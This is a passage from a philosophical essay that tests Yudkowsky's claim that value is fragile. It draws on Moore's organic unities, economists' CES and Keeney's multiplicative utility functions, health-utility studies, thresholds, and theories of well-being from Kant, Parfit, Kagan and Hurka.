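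An additive world can have more than one critical ingredient if it also contains something bad in itself. Suppose a world contains two goods worth 100 each and suffering worth −95, for a total of 105. Losing either good leaves 5, which is just under 5% of 105, so both goods are critical. This world is fragile because the suffering offsets nearly all the value of one good, so losing the other removes almost the whole surplus. The proof that an additive world has at most one critical ingredient does not apply here because it assumes that nothing in the world has negative value.

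Zimmerman distinguishes three ways a whole can affect the goodness of one of its parts, developing the idea of "defeat" from the American philosopher Roderick Chisholm. A whole that is good, but less good than the part, mitigates the part's value. A whole that is not good at all nullifies it, and one that is evil inverts it. Zimmerman uses these terms for cases such as malicious pleasure, but they also fit a future that has lost an ingredient. Value may not collapse if the loss only mitigates the goodness of what remains, but it does if the loss nullifies or inverts that goodness.

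Yudkowsky's examples seem closest to nullification. In the essay that Read the Sequences reprints, he calls the dull future he fears "Something whose loss you wouldn't mourn", not a horror we should be glad to prevent. So the exception is real, but he can't rely on it for the futures he describes, which would have to be close to worthless without being bad.

Losing an ingredient is also different from replacing it with its opposite. In Moore's example in *The Ideal*, somebody feels an emotion suited to beauty towards something ugly, which means ugliness has replaced beauty. The strong claim is about worlds that lack one ingredient and keep the rest, so a world that also gains an evil is not a fair test of it.

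### Moore's own examples

In Moore's account of enjoying beauty, losing either awareness or the appropriate emotion does destroy nearly all the value. He thinks that each is worth little or nothing without the other, and he observes in *The Ideal* that nearly all the value of such a whole comes from combining its parts.

That reasoning works only because there are two parts, and Moore adds a third. He argues in *The Ideal* that a true belief that the beautiful object exists makes the experience much better, though the belief is worth very little by itself. For example, admiring a real landscape is better than imagining an equally beautiful one. But awareness and emotion together have very great value even without the belief, whereas the belief combined with only one of them does not.

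Suppose awareness, emotion and true belief are worth 1 each alone. Awareness and emotion together are worth 40, true belief with either one of them is worth 2, and all three together are worth 100. Losing either awareness or emotion leaves 2% of the value, so both are critical. Losing true belief leaves 40%. Each of the three adds far more to the whole than it is worth alone, but only awareness and emotion are critical.

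Yudkowsky suggests that a future of pleasant feelings with nothing real behind them might have lost nearly all its value. Moore, who introduced organic unities, considers a very similar case in which the missing ingredient is true belief. He imagines one person who spends eternity enjoying beautiful scenery and the company of admirable people, none of which exists. He judges a universe containing only this person to be greatly inferior to one in which everything the person believes in is real. But he also says that such enjoyments include great positive goods even when the belief is false. So he thinks the loss of true belief greatly reduces the value without destroying nearly all of it.

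On Moore's view, the value of deserved punishment is also non-additive, but it can't collapse, because the whole has no positive value to lose. If wickedness is again worth −10 and punished wickedness −5, removing the punishment lowers the value from −5 to −10. Dividing −10 by −5 gives a retained share of 200%, which is meaningless as a measure of how much value survives.

Losing a part can even make a whole better. Moore holds in *The Ideal* that a villain's hatred is worse when he delights in it. If so, taking the pleasure away improves the whole, even if pleasure is good by itself.

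The examples of collapse are about single experiences, but a future contains many experiences, along with other things. Suppose that value adds up across separate experiences, and that losing emotion leaves 2% of the value of every experience that depends on it. If those experiences supply 70% of the future's value, the future still keeps about 31% of its value. They would have to supply about 97% of the future's value for it to keep only 5%.

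Moore might accept a figure that high. He holds in *The Ideal* that personal affection and the enjoyment of beauty include by far the greatest goods we can imagine, and that both require awareness and appropriate emotion. If almost all the value of the future lay in these two kinds of experience, awareness and emotion would both be critical, and the fragility thesis would be true. But this argument depends on Moore's very short list of great goods. Someone who thinks achievement is also a great good, and would keep much of its value among people who felt nothing, could accept everything he says about organic unities and still reject the conclusion.

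## How strong must complementarity be?

Yudkowsky's thesis requires ingredients that are complements, but complementarity comes in degrees. Music and knowledge might be slightly better in a world with friendship, or they might be pointless without it. Friendship is critical only if the truth is close to the second case. Economists and decision analysts use formulas in which a single number sets the degree of complementarity. They did not design these formulas for the value of the future, so the worked figures below are illustrations, not findings.

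### From the sum to the minimum

Economists often describe how inputs combine with the constant-elasticity function. Applied to ingredients, it is

V = (a(1) × x(1)^r + … + a(n) × x(n)^r)^(1/r),

where x(i) is the amount of ingredient i, a(i) is its weight, and the weights add up to 1. In words: raise each amount to the power r, take the weighted average, then undo the power. Let each amount be a share of what a very good future would contain, so that this future has a value of 1, and let V be measured by gambles, with extinction at 0.

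*The Origins of the CES Production Function* (2020) recounts that Kenneth Arrow, Hollis Chenery, Bagicha Minhas and Robert Solow introduced the function in a 1961 paper on capital and labour. CES stands for "constant elasticity of substitution". *The Elasticity of Substitution* traces the concept of this elasticity to John Hicks and Joan Robinson in the early 1930s. It is the percentage change in the ratio of two inputs that goes with a 1% change in the rate at which one can replace the other. When it is high, one input can easily make up for another. The elasticity is constant in this function because it equals 1/(1 − r) whatever the amounts of the inputs.

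At r = 1 the elasticity is infinite and V is a weighted sum, so value is additive. As r falls towards 0, the elasticity falls to 1 and V approaches the weighted geometric mean, x(1)^a(1) × … × x(n)^a(n), which economists call the Cobb–Douglas function. As r falls without limit, the elasticity approaches 0 and V approaches the amount of the scarcest ingredient. The forum post *On the fragility of values* assumes this minimum rule, called the Leontief function, for its hundred components.

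Economists call an input essential if output is zero without it, however much there is of everything else. Partha Dasgupta and Geoffrey Heal used the idea in 1974 to study economies that run down an exhaustible resource. In the constant-elasticity function, no ingredient is essential if r is above 0, and every ingredient with a positive weight is essential if r is 0 or below. When r is positive, a missing ingredient adds 0 to the average, but the others can still produce output. When r is negative, x^r grows without limit as x shrinks to 0, and raising the average to the negative power 1/r brings output to 0.

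Suppose ten ingredients have equal weights and a world loses one of them completely. If r is positive, the average falls from 1 to 0.9, so the retained share is 0.9^(1/r). The last column of the table shows what happens if the world instead keeps 1% of the ingredient.

| r | Elasticity | Retained share with one ingredient absent | Retained share with it at 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (sum) | infinite | 90% | 90% |
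| 0.5 | 2 | 81% | 83% |
| 0.1 | 1.11 | 35% | 69% |
| 0.05 | 1.05 | 12% | 66% |
| 0 (geometric mean) | 1 | 0% | 63% |
| −1 | 0.5 | 0% | 9% |
| no lower limit (minimum) | 0 | 0% | 1% |

At r = 0.5, value is already far from additive. Each ingredient alone is worth 0.1 squared, or 0.01, so the whole is worth ten times the sum of the separate values, yet losing one ingredient removes only 19% of the value. At r = 0.1, the whole is worth a billion times the sum of the separate values, and losing one ingredient still leaves about a third of the value. Losing one ingredient leaves 5% or less only if r is about 0.035 or lower.

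The retained share also determines how much more of everything else would make up for the loss. Doubling every amount doubles V, so at r = 0.5 a world without friendship is as good as the full one if it has about 23% more of the other nine ingredients. At r = 0.1 it needs nearly three times as much of them, at the 5% mark it needs twenty times as much, and if friendship is essential, no amount is enough.

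"Complement" has two meanings here. Growiec and Muck follow the convention of calling inputs gross complements if the elasticity is below 1 and substitutes if it is above 1. The sense that matters for Moore and Yudkowsky is broader: things are complements if each adds more when the others are present, which is true of all ingredients with r below 1. So the ingredients of a good future could be complements in this sense even though an economist would classify them as substitutes, and in that case no ingredient is essential.

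Unless the ingredients are strictly essential, each one also matters less as the list gets longer, which is awkward for anyone who thinks that value is both complex and fragile. With two equally weighted ingredients, losing either one leaves only 5% of the value if r is 0.23. For a single loss to do the same damage, r has to fall to 0.035 with ten ingredients and to about 0.003 with a hundred.

Unequal weights help the defender somewhat. At r = 0.1, any ingredient with a weight of at least 0.26 is critical. Up to three ingredients could therefore be critical while a dozen minor ones were not, which is the pattern Yudkowsky describes.

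An r of 0 or below doesn't fit that pattern, because it makes everything on the list essential, including minor items such as good reputation. A defender can avoid this by nesting one function inside another. For example, value might be consciousness times variety times the average of eight other ingredients. Losing consciousness or variety then leaves no value, while losing friendship, one of the eight, leaves seven eighths of it. The formula is consistent and gives the thesis, but only because the defender decided in advance which two ingredients to place outside the average.

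### Absence and scarcity

The last two columns of the table differ sharply at r = 0. The geometric mean is zero if friendship is completely absent, but if the world has 1% of the friendship it could have had, 63% of the value remains, because 0.01^0.1 is 0.63. With one millionth of the full amount of friendship, 25% of the value remains. The value falls to 5% only when friendship is at about one ten-trillionth of the full amount.

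If an ingredient is essential, the value of a future can depend heavily on whether it contains none of that ingredient or a tiny amount. Suppose value is the geometric mean of ten ingredients, one of which is friendship, and a very good future would contain ten trillion friendships. The same future with no friendships would be worth nothing, but with a single friendship it would keep about 5% of its value. Few people who find a friendless future terrible would think that one friendship makes such a difference.

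A defender who says that severe scarcity is nearly as bad as absence needs r to be well below 0. At r = −1, cutting one ingredient to 1% leaves 1/(0.9 + 10), or about 9%, of the value. Lowering that to 5% requires an r of about −1.4, an elasticity of roughly 0.4. These values also imply large losses from milder shortages. At r = −1, a world with a tenth of the friendship it could have had keeps 53% of its value, compared with 79% for the geometric mean.

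The minimum rule is harsher still. Under it, halving one ingredient halves the value of the world, however plentiful the others are. It also implies that more of any other ingredient adds no value until the scarcest one increases. If knowledge were at 0.5 and everything else at 0.6, much more music and friendship would add nothing. This is a much stronger claim than that people need some knowledge to live well.

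Someone can therefore accept that the complete absence of an ingredient would ruin the future but deny that having somewhat too little of it would. Yudkowsky's examples are mostly absences, such as a future with no variety or no consciousness, and the first claim is enough for these. But the phone number analogy and the talk of goals that are 90% right also suggest the second claim.

To say that a world has 1% of the friendship it might have had, we also need a measure of friendship with a meaningful zero, just as we need one for value. Counting friends, hours or depth of feeling could give different percentages. Complete absence doesn't raise this problem, because a world without friendship has zero on all of these measures.

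### Multiplicative utility

Using the constant-elasticity function means assuming a formula without explaining why anyone's values should fit it. The American decision analysts Ralph Keeney and Howard Raiffa instead asked which simple conditions a person's preferences meet, then derived the formula from those conditions. Keeney (1975), in *Multiattribute Utility Analysis*, uses two such conditions for choices in which several attributes matter.

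Two attributes are preferentially independent of the rest if the trade-offs between them don't depend on how much there is of anything else. For example, someone would give up the same amount of music for a given gain in knowledge whether friendship is plentiful or absent. An attribute is utility independent of the rest if preferences between gambles on that attribute alone don't depend on the levels of the others. For example, someone who prefers a guaranteed moderate amount of music to a coin flip between a lot and none would have the same preference in a world without friendship.

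Keeney (1976) points out in *Utility Independence Properties on Overlapping Attributes* that the condition about gambles is stronger when both conditions apply to the same attributes, since a certain outcome is a gamble with one possible result. Neither condition implies that value is additive. For example, friendship can make music much more valuable without changing anyone's preferences between gambles on music.

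For two attributes that are utility independent of each other, the result looks familiar. Keeney (1971), in *Risk Independence and Multiattributed Utility Functions*, derives

V(W) = v(1) + v(2) + K × v(1) × v(2),

where K is a constant to be found by asking the person about the combination. This is Moore's equation with his extra amount c equal to K times the two separate values. In the earlier example of contemplating a beautiful object, the parts are worth 10 and 1 and the extra is 60, so K is 6. Moore says nothing about how c would change if a part were worth less. On Keeney's conditions, halving the value of the contemplation also halves the extra.

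For three or more attributes, Keeney's theorem is that if one attribute is utility independent of the others, and each pair that includes it is preferentially independent of the rest, then the person's utility function is either additive or multiplicative. The multiplicative form is

1 + K × V = (1 + K × k(1) × u(1)) × … × (1 + K × k(n) × u(n)).

Here u(i) runs from 0 when attribute i is at its worst to 1 when it is at its best, and V, the value of the whole, runs from 0 when every attribute is at its worst to 1 when every attribute is at its best. The weight k(i) is the value of V when attribute i is at its best and all the others are at their worst. In the terms used so far, k(i) is the separate value of an ingredient as a share of the value of the whole.

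If the weights add up to 1, value is additive. If they add up to less than 1, K is positive and the attributes are complements. If they add up to more than 1, K lies between −1 and 0 and the attributes are substitutes.

Now take ten ingredients with the same weight k, and write q for 1 + K × k. Each ingredient that is present multiplies the right-hand side by q, and each one that is absent multiplies it by 1. With all ten present, V is 1, so

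1 + K = q^10, which gives K = q^10 − 1.

With one ingredient missing,

1 + K × V(W − i) = q^9, which gives V(W − i) = (q^9 − 1)/K.

Since the full value is 1, the retained share is

(q^9 − 1)/(q^10 − 1).

The ten separate values add up to 10 × k, which is 10 × (q − 1)/(q^10 − 1). When q = 2, K is 1,023 and each ingredient alone is worth 1/1,023, so the ten separate values add up to about 1% of the whole. If one ingredient is lost, the other nine are together worth 511/1,023, or just under half.

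| q | Sum of the ten separate values, as a share of the whole | Retained share after one loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (substitutes) | about 500% | 99.9% |
| 1 (additive) | 100% | 90% |
| 1.147 | 50% | 83% |
| 2 | 1% | 50% |
| 10 | about one hundred-millionth | 10% |
| 20 | about one fifty-billionth | 5% |

Suppose the parts taken singly add up to half the whole, which is the case that most resembles the everyday idea of a whole that is more than the sum of its parts. Losing one ingredient then leaves 83% of the value, not much less than the 90% left in an additive world. When q is large, the retained share is close to 1/q, so for a 95% loss, adding the one missing ingredient must multiply the world's value by about twenty. Each of the ten ingredients must also be almost worthless alone. As K grows without limit, V becomes a pure product of the ten levels and every ingredient is essential.

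The figures in the last row are far more extreme than the earlier minimum of 18 times the sum of the separate values. That minimum is enough only if all the extra value depends on having all ten ingredients at once. In the multiplicative form, smaller groups of ingredients also have extra value, and the groups without friendship keep theirs when friendship is lost.

A defender of fragility can therefore reduce the required numbers by rejecting the independence conditions. Suppose value is an ordinary sum of the amounts of ten ingredients, plus a large bonus that depends on their product. If the eight ingredients other than music and knowledge are absent, there is no bonus, and someone may be indifferent between a full measure of music with no knowledge and half of each. If those eight are present, half of each is much better, because having no knowledge would eliminate the bonus. The trade-off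 between music and knowledge then depends on the other ingredients, which violates preferential independence.

This may well be a reasonable way to value things. But without the condition on pairs, no single constant describes all the interactions. Keeney (1971) shows that if we assume only that each attribute is utility independent of all the others, we need to know the value of every combination of best and worst levels, and ten ingredients have 1,024 of these. The defender's case then rests on direct judgements about the ten combinations in which exactly one ingredient is missing, and the formula adds nothing to them.

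### Does taking logarithms make value additive?

If value, V, is the geometric mean of ten ingredients, then log V is a weighted sum of their logarithms. Log V also ranks any two futures in the same order as V does, provided V is above zero in both. A critic may conclude that whether value is additive depends only on the scale we choose for it.

The objection applies well beyond pure products. In the constant-elasticity function, V^r is a weighted sum. In the multiplicative example with q = 2, the logarithm to base 2 of 1 + 1,023 × V is the number of ingredients present. On this scale the full future scores 10 and a future without friendship scores 9, so losing friendship leaves 90% of the value instead of 50%. For q = 20, a similar rescaling with logarithms to base 20 raises the retained share from 5% to 90%. So a complete ranking of futures, from best to worst, is no evidence for or against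 fragility.

But preferences over gambles provide more information than a ranking. They leave only the zero and the unit of the scale open, as Keeney (1976) notes. Taking logarithms changes more than the zero and the unit, so it changes how some gambles rank by expected value.

Suppose that a worthless future has none of the ten ingredients and is no better or worse than extinction. Someone whose choices between gambles fit the row for q = 2 finds a future without friendship as good as a 50% chance of the full future and a 50% chance of extinction. Someone whose choices fit the logarithmic scale would give up the future without friendship for such a gamble only if the chance of the full future were at least 90%. The two people rank all futures identically, but their choices would show that they disagree about how bad it is to lose friendship.

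A more direct test of additivity compares two coin flips. The first results in either a world rich in both friendship and knowledge or a world poor in both. The second results in either a world rich in friendship but poor in knowledge or a world rich in knowledge but poor in friendship. Each ingredient has a 50% chance of being plentiful in both flips, so someone whose values are additive must be indifferent between them.

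If value is instead the product of the two amounts, with 4 for plenty and 1 for little, the first coin flip averages (16 + 1)/2 = 8.5 and the second averages 4, so someone who values the amounts this way should prefer the first. On the logarithmic scale, both have the same average. Preferring the first is therefore evidence of complementarity, not a side effect of notation.

If friendship is essential, the logarithmic scale also makes a future without any friendship infinitely bad, because the logarithm of zero is minus infinity. Someone who used this scale for gambles would not accept even a tiny chance of such a future for any finite gain. That violates continuity, one of the conditions the gamble scale depends on. The objection is therefore much more plausible when an ingredient is scarce than when it is completely absent.

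Gambles may still measure caution as well as value. A person might demand a 90% chance of the full future because they hate risking extinction, even though they think a friendless future has lost half of what matters. This caution makes incomplete futures look better on the gamble scale, and so makes value look less fragile.

Health research gives some idea of how large such an effect can be. In *Development of a multiplicative, multi-attribute utility function and eight single-attribute utility functions*, Noto, Shiroiwa and colleagues (2020) asked people in Japan to place states of health on a "feeling thermometer" and to choose between guaranteed states and gambles. They converted thermometer scores into gamble scores by raising them to a power, 0.75 for one group of respondents and 0.84 for the other. A state halfway up the thermometer gets a gamble score of about 0.60 in the first group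 and 0.56 in the second. If the same curves held near the bottom, which the researchers did not test, a thermometer score of 5% would become about 11% or 8%. These increases are noticeable, but much smaller than the increase from 5% to 90% that a logarithm can produce.

### What evidence could there be?

The best-established case of strict complementarity comes from health economics. Quality-adjusted life years multiply the length of a life by a number for its quality, so ten years at a quality of 0.7 count as seven. In *The Zero-Condition*, Miyamoto, Wakker and colleagues (1998) ask what justifies multiplying. They start from the zero-condition, the fact that if somebody lives for zero years in a state of health, it can't matter which state it is.

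They also need to assume that people are risk neutral about length of life, meaning that an uncertain number of years is as good as its average for certain. Together, these two conditions imply that value is the product of quality and length. Since people usually aren't risk neutral in this way, Miyamoto and colleagues also derive a version that allows the value of extra years to diminish. Quality and length still multiply, provided that people would choose the same gambles on length in every state of health that isn't equal in value to death.

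The zero-condition is true by definition, because "healthy for zero years" and "ill for zero years" describe the same outcome. Miyamoto and colleagues say that violations are impossible. If a defender could show something similar for an ingredient of the future, no survey would be needed. Consciousness is perhaps the best candidate, since a world with no conscious beings contains no enjoyment by definition. But Yudkowsky imagines such a world as still containing real discoveries, and the meanings of the words don't settle whether those discoveries are worth anything.

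Variety and friendship are weaker candidates for an ingredient whose loss would destroy all value. A pleasant hour repeated forever is still a series of pleasant hours, and a world without friends can still contain music. Anyone who says that the hours or the music would lose all their value has to argue for it.

Where meaning doesn't settle the matter, we can ask people. Noto and colleagues asked about eight attributes of health: vision, hearing, speech, walking, dexterity, emotion, cognition and pain. Their analysis covers 1,037 people in five Japanese cities, 774 of whom gave the ratings used to build a formula for the value of a health state. They rated, among other states, ones in which one attribute is at its worst level and the other seven are perfect. The formula has Keeney and Raiffa's multiplicative form and sets being dead at 0 and perfect health at 1.

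With cognition at its worst and everything else perfect, about 37% of the value of perfect health remains. With hearing at its worst, 54% remains, and the figures for the other six attributes fall in between. Seven of the eight losses destroy more than half the value. If the value were a sum of parts, none of them negative, at most one loss could do that. This is strong evidence that the attributes are complements.

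The estimates also show that strong complementarity can be far from collapse. We can use them to calculate what each attribute would be worth if it alone were perfect and the other seven were at their worst. The eight values add up to roughly 1% or 2% of the value of perfect health, though Noto and colleagues don't report this figure and rounding makes it imprecise. For ten equal attributes and a sum of 1%, the multiplicative formula predicted that half the value would remain after one was lost, which is close to what these respondents' answers imply.

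No single loss causes anything like a collapse, but several moderate losses can multiply to produce one. When cognition and emotion are both at their worst, about 14% of the value remains, and when walking is at its worst as well, about 6% remains. Yudkowsky's claim, however, is about single losses.

These numbers are an uncertain guide to the value of futures. Health is only one part of a life, and the respondents were not thinking about whole worlds. The worst level of pain is pain that prevents most activities, so it already includes other losses, which probably makes the attributes look more complementary than they are. Noto and colleagues also chose the multiplicative form in advance. They then compared its predictions with direct ratings of 53 states by a separate group of 263 people and found an agreement of 0.74 on a scale where 1 is perfect, which is good but does not rule out other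 patterns.

A more basic problem is that we may not be able to learn from ordinary shortages what happens when an ingredient disappears completely. Suppose there are ten equal ingredients and one falls by half. The world keeps 93.5% of its value if r = 0.1 and 93.1% if r = −0.1, a difference too small for any survey to detect. If the ingredient falls to a tenth, the figures are 81% and 77%. If it disappears, they are 35% and zero. So we could measure very precisely how people feel about having somewhat less friendship and still not know whether a world without any would be worth a third as much as the full one or nothing. Measurements of how well capital and labour replace each other have the same limitation, and they are also about output rather than what is good for its own sake.

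The remaining option is to ask people directly about complete absence. Keeney (1975) describes an early study in which Yntema and Klem asked twenty US Air Force pilots how safe it was to land with different combinations of cloud ceiling, visibility and remaining fuel. They fitted a formula to each pilot's answers, tested it against the pilot's choices between forty pairs of situations, and found the results satisfactory. Researchers could study judgements about futures in the same way. According to *Multiplicative Utility Functions*, people would need to consider only two attributes at a time, or gambles on one, to check whether the multiplicative form applies. But unlike the pilots, who had often landed in poor conditions, people judging futures would have no experience of cases such as a galaxy without friendship.

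Compensation might be easier to ask about than gambles. If friendship is critical at the 5% level and value doubles when everything doubles, a friendless future needs about twenty times as much of every other good to match the full one. Someone who thinks three times as much would be enough is committed to a retained share of about a third. Someone who thinks no amount would be enough is treating friendship as essential, though they should check whether they would say the same if the future contained a few friends. A person may well think that no amount would make up for losing consciousness but that three times as much would make up for losing friendship. Yudkowsky's thesis requires the extreme answer for at least two ingredients.

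## Can thresholds, conditions or ranked goods supply the missing premise?

The formulas that economists and decision analysts use to combine goods make an ingredient critical only at extreme parameter values. Philosophers have described other ways for goods to depend on one another, and some would produce a near-total collapse directly. A future might be worthless until it has a minimum amount of some ingredient. Other things might be good only if a particular good is present. Or some goods might outrank others, so that no amount of the lower ones could make up for losing the higher.

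### A minimum amount

Take ten ingredients again, each with an amount between 0 and 100% of what a very good future would contain. Suppose that a future with less than 30% of the friendship it could have had is worth nothing, and that above this line the amount of friendship makes no difference. In symbols,

V = f(x) × A,

where x is the amount of friendship, A is the average amount of the other nine ingredients, and f(x) is 1 if x is at least 0.3 and 0 otherwise. In words: the other ingredients count in full if there is enough friendship, and for nothing if there isn't.

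If a future's value depends only on friendship staying above a 30% threshold, the future loses nothing when friendship falls from 100% to 31%. If friendship then falls to 29%, the future loses all its value, and losing the remaining friendship makes it no worse. So a small loss threatens only a future that is already close to the threshold.

Losing friendship entirely, by contrast, puts a future below the minimum however much friendship it had at first. The minimum therefore makes friendship a critical ingredient, and if variety has a minimum too, Yudkowsky's thesis follows. But a minimum supports only the claim about complete absence, since 90% of an ingredient would usually be enough to meet it.

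A minimum avoids the geometric mean's jump in value between no friendships and one, because one friendship is now no better than none. But it creates a new jump at the minimum. If a very good future contains ten trillion friendships, a future with exactly three trillion would be at the minimum, and would lose all its value if two friends fell out. On the gamble scale, it would be better to run a 99% risk of extinction than to lose that one friendship for certain. Hardly anybody would believe this, however much they value friendship.

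Defenders of a minimum can reply that the line is vague, just as no exact number of hairs separates bald people from everyone else, but each way of understanding this vagueness raises a problem. If there is an exact line and we merely can't find it, losing one friendship can still make a future's value collapse. If there is no fact about where the line is, futures in the borderline range have no definite value, and we can't say what share of their value they retain. If futures in that range are partly good, value must fall gradually across it, so the minimum has become a steep curve.

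A steep curve may be what most people have in mind anyway. One example is

f(x) = x^10 / (x^10 + 0.3^10),

which is one half when friendship is at 30%, close to 1 well above that level and close to 0 well below it. The table assumes that the other nine ingredients are at their full amounts.

| Amount of friendship | Value with a sharp minimum | Value with a steep curve |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100% | 100% |
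| 50% | 100% | 99% |
| 40% | 100% | 95% |
| 31% | 100% | 58% |
| 29% | 0% | 42% |
| 20% | 0% | 2% |
| 0% | 0% | 0% |

On the curve, a future without friendship is still worthless, and a future with about 22% of the full amount of friendship keeps only 5% of the full value. But if the full amount is ten trillion friendships, no single friendship is ever worth as much as a trillionth of the full value. The curve is still arbitrary, and we would have to justify two numbers for it instead of the one for the minimum. With a power of 2 instead of 10, a future with a tenth of the full amount of friendship would keep about 11% of the full value instead of almost none.

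A threshold is less arbitrary if something relevant changes there. Woodard's *Hybrid Theories* describes such a threshold in Jennifer Hawkins's theory of well-being, which compares the lives open to a person by their informed preferences and their mood. Preferences take priority until the person's mood is so low that it distorts their judgement, for example because they are depressed enough to think that everything in their life is worthless. Below that point, mood takes priority. The distortion is a reason to put a threshold there, but crossing it changes what matters most for the person and doesn't make their life worthless. Yudkowsky's defenders would need an equally good reason for a threshold below which nothing has value.

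*Value Superiority* (Arrhenius and Rabinowicz, 2015) quotes a passage by the philosopher James Griffin that comes closer to supplying the premise. Griffin describes a level of life just good enough to go on with, where satisfying relationships, understanding, the appreciation of beauty and accomplishment are all impossible. A life that sinks to that level plausibly loses much of its value, but it has lost four or five ingredients, and the strong claim is about losing one.

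### What a condition covers

Kant thought that happiness, like every good other than a good will, is good only in a person who has a good will. On his view, a cruel man's happiness isn't a good at all, rather than a small good that his cruelty outweighs.

Dancy, who holds that even intrinsic value varies with context, calls this kind of background condition an enabler. For example, a promise gives someone a reason to act only if nobody forced them to make it. The absence of force enables the promise to be a reason, but is not itself a second reason. Similarly, something that enables a good thing to have value need not have any value of its own. People could therefore leave it off a complete list of good things, and a future with everything on the list might still be worth nothing.

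Many features affect how much a thing is worth without determining whether it is worth anything. Philosophers call these modifiers. Suppose that ten goods contribute 10 each to a future worth 100, and that friendship doubles the value of the other nine. Without friendship, each of the nine is worth 5, so 45% of the value remains. For only 5% to remain, friendship would have to multiply the value of the other goods by eighteen. If friendship were a true condition, there would be no multiplier to justify, because the other goods would be worth nothing without it.

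But the size of the loss depends on how many goods the condition covers. If friendship is a condition only of the value of shared jokes, losing it removes 10 for friendship and 10 for the jokes, and 80% remains. If it is a condition of eight of the other nine goods, 10% remains, which is twice the limit for a near-total collapse. With goods of equal size, friendship is critical only if all nine other goods depend on it.

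The examples that persuade people that some goods are conditional are usually too narrow to show that losing one ingredient would make everything else worthless. Malicious pleasure, for instance, shows at most that pleasure isn't good when it is taken in someone's suffering. It doesn't follow that music or knowledge would be worthless in a world without friendship.

Kant's condition is broad enough, since he applies it to everything except the good will. It makes the good will critical, at least if a good will must exist for anything to be good. But the dependence runs in one direction, because a good will keeps its full worth in an unhappy person. A future could therefore lose happiness without losing what Kant considered unconditionally good. Yudkowsky needs at least two critical ingredients, and Kant's view supplies only one, which isn't among Yudkowsky's three candidates. The condition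 also applies person by person, so if a tenth of the population became wicked, only their own happiness would stop counting.

### Enjoyment and a worthy object

Some theories of well-being hold that nothing benefits a person unless it combines a worthy object with the right attitude to it. Woodard traces their appeal to two worries. Richard Kraut, an American philosopher, imagines a man who hires a crew and a fleet of trucks to knock down as many icicles as possible before they melt. Kraut thinks that getting what he wants does this man no good, which suggests that people benefit only from things that are worth wanting. The other worry is that a life full of knowledge and achievement doesn't seem good for someone who is indifferent to it.

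In a passage from *Reasons and Persons* (1984) that Hurka quotes, Derek Parfit suggests we might believe that pleasure has "little or no value" without goods such as knowledge, mutual love and the awareness of beauty, and that these goods have little or no value without pleasure. Shelly Kagan has explored a similar theory, on which people are well off if and only if their lives contain objective goods and they enjoy having them. Woodard calls this structure joint necessity.

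If each element is worthless without the other, both are critical. The two losses also look much like two of Yudkowsky's candidates: a future of pleasant feelings with nothing real behind them and a future of real discoveries with nobody to enjoy them. Of the views that philosophers hold for independent reasons, this one is perhaps the best match for his thesis.

Hurka distinguishes radical versions of these theories, on which each element alone has no value, from moderate versions, on which it has some. Parfit's phrase "little or no" is compatible with both. Having little value left would still be a near-total collapse, provided that "little" means at most 5%.

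This makes one well-known objection less damaging to fragility than to the theories themselves. In an example from Brad Hooker, which Woodard quotes, Ajay already has some success in pursuing worthwhile goals and then discovers a drink he can savour each night before bed. Hooker thinks Ajay is now slightly better off, although the pleasure has nothing to do with his goals. If Hooker is right, enjoyment without a worthy object has some value and the radical version is false. But a nightly drink could easily be worth less than 5% of a good life.

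Kagan's possible answer to Hooker is that every sensory pleasure may be a case of enjoying the goodness of one's own body. Ajay's enjoyment of the drink would then have a worthy object. But so would the enjoyment of any other pleasant sensation, so the defender of fragility could no longer say that a future full of such sensations lacks worthy objects of enjoyment.

Hurka's own counterexamples are more threatening, because he thinks each element alone can have significant value. He imagines Picasso painting and Tiger Woods playing golf only for the money. Either would happily count blades of grass if it paid better. Their lives are otherwise full of pleasure, and Woods enjoys walking down the fairways in the sun, but he takes no pleasure in the golf as such. Hurka judges that Woods's life is still significantly better than if he had earned the same money counting grass. As an example of pleasure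 without knowledge, Hurka considers Aristotle's pleasure in what Aristotle wrongly took to be knowledge of the laws of motion. He thinks this pleasure was also significantly good, because it would have been the right response to real knowledge.

Both judgements seem right to me as comparisons of lives, but the golf example doesn't quite match the future Yudkowsky fears, because Woods has many other pleasures and nobody in that future enjoys anything.

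An example by Alexander Sarch, which Hurka also discusses, comes closer to it. Sarch imagines someone who cannot feel pleasure or pain but achieves many remarkable goals, and says that this life is surely better than an equally joyless one spent watching paint dry. That is hard to deny, but the better life could still be worth only a twentieth of what it would be worth with joy in it.

Hurka describes a smoother alternative he calls balancing. The less pleasure a life contains relative to knowledge or achievement, the more a little extra pleasure is worth. In the joyless life Sarch describes, even a tiny pleasure would add more than any single achievement does. Balancing explains why such a life seems to lack something so important, without making the achievements worthless. But Hurka concedes that on this view a vast amount of knowledge could, in theory, make up for having no pleasure, so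 pleasure isn't strictly essential.

Woodard also shows that enjoyment and worth can enhance each other without either being necessary. In his illustration, enjoyment counts for more when its object is better, and the object counts for more when someone enjoys it, but each still counts for something alone. One formula with this shape, where E is the amount of enjoyment and G the goodness of its object, is

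W = E + G + 2 × E × G.

With one unit of each, well-being is 4, and losing the enjoyment leaves 1, or 25%. With ten units of each, well-being is 220, and losing the enjoyment leaves 10, or less than 5%. So losing all enjoyment can remove a larger share of well-being from a very good life than from a modest one. This result depends on the interaction growing without limit, which few people would accept without argument.

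These theories are also about well-being, and a future may contain other things of value. Kagan allows that unenjoyed knowledge can make somebody's life go better even though it doesn't make the person better off. Hurka explains that Susan Wolf's similar theory is about meaning, which she regards as only one element of a good life. Concluding from these theories that a future without enjoyment is nearly worthless also requires the premise that nearly all of a future's value consists of well-being.

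Hurka also points out that the ingredients can all be present without being connected in the way the condition requires. Somebody who eats chocolate while reading poetry, and enjoys only the chocolate, has both a pleasure and a worthy activity but isn't enjoying the poetry. A future could likewise contain great art and great pleasure and fail the condition completely, because all the pleasure came from something other than the art.

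### Higher and lower goods

The philosopher W. D. Ross thought it likely that no amount of pleasure equals any amount of virtue. Arrhenius and Rabinowicz call this relation strong superiority, where any amount of one good is better than any amount of another. In weak superiority, some sufficient amount of the first good is better than any amount of the second. In contrast to both relations, someone may prefer a week in Stockholm to a week in Copenhagen but change their mind if the Copenhagen trip is long enough.

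Parfit imagines choosing between two lives. In the Century of Ecstasy, he would live for another hundred years of extremely high quality. In the Drab Eternity, he would live forever, but the only good things would be muzak and potatoes. He thinks the century would be better for him, although every day of the eternity would be worth living.

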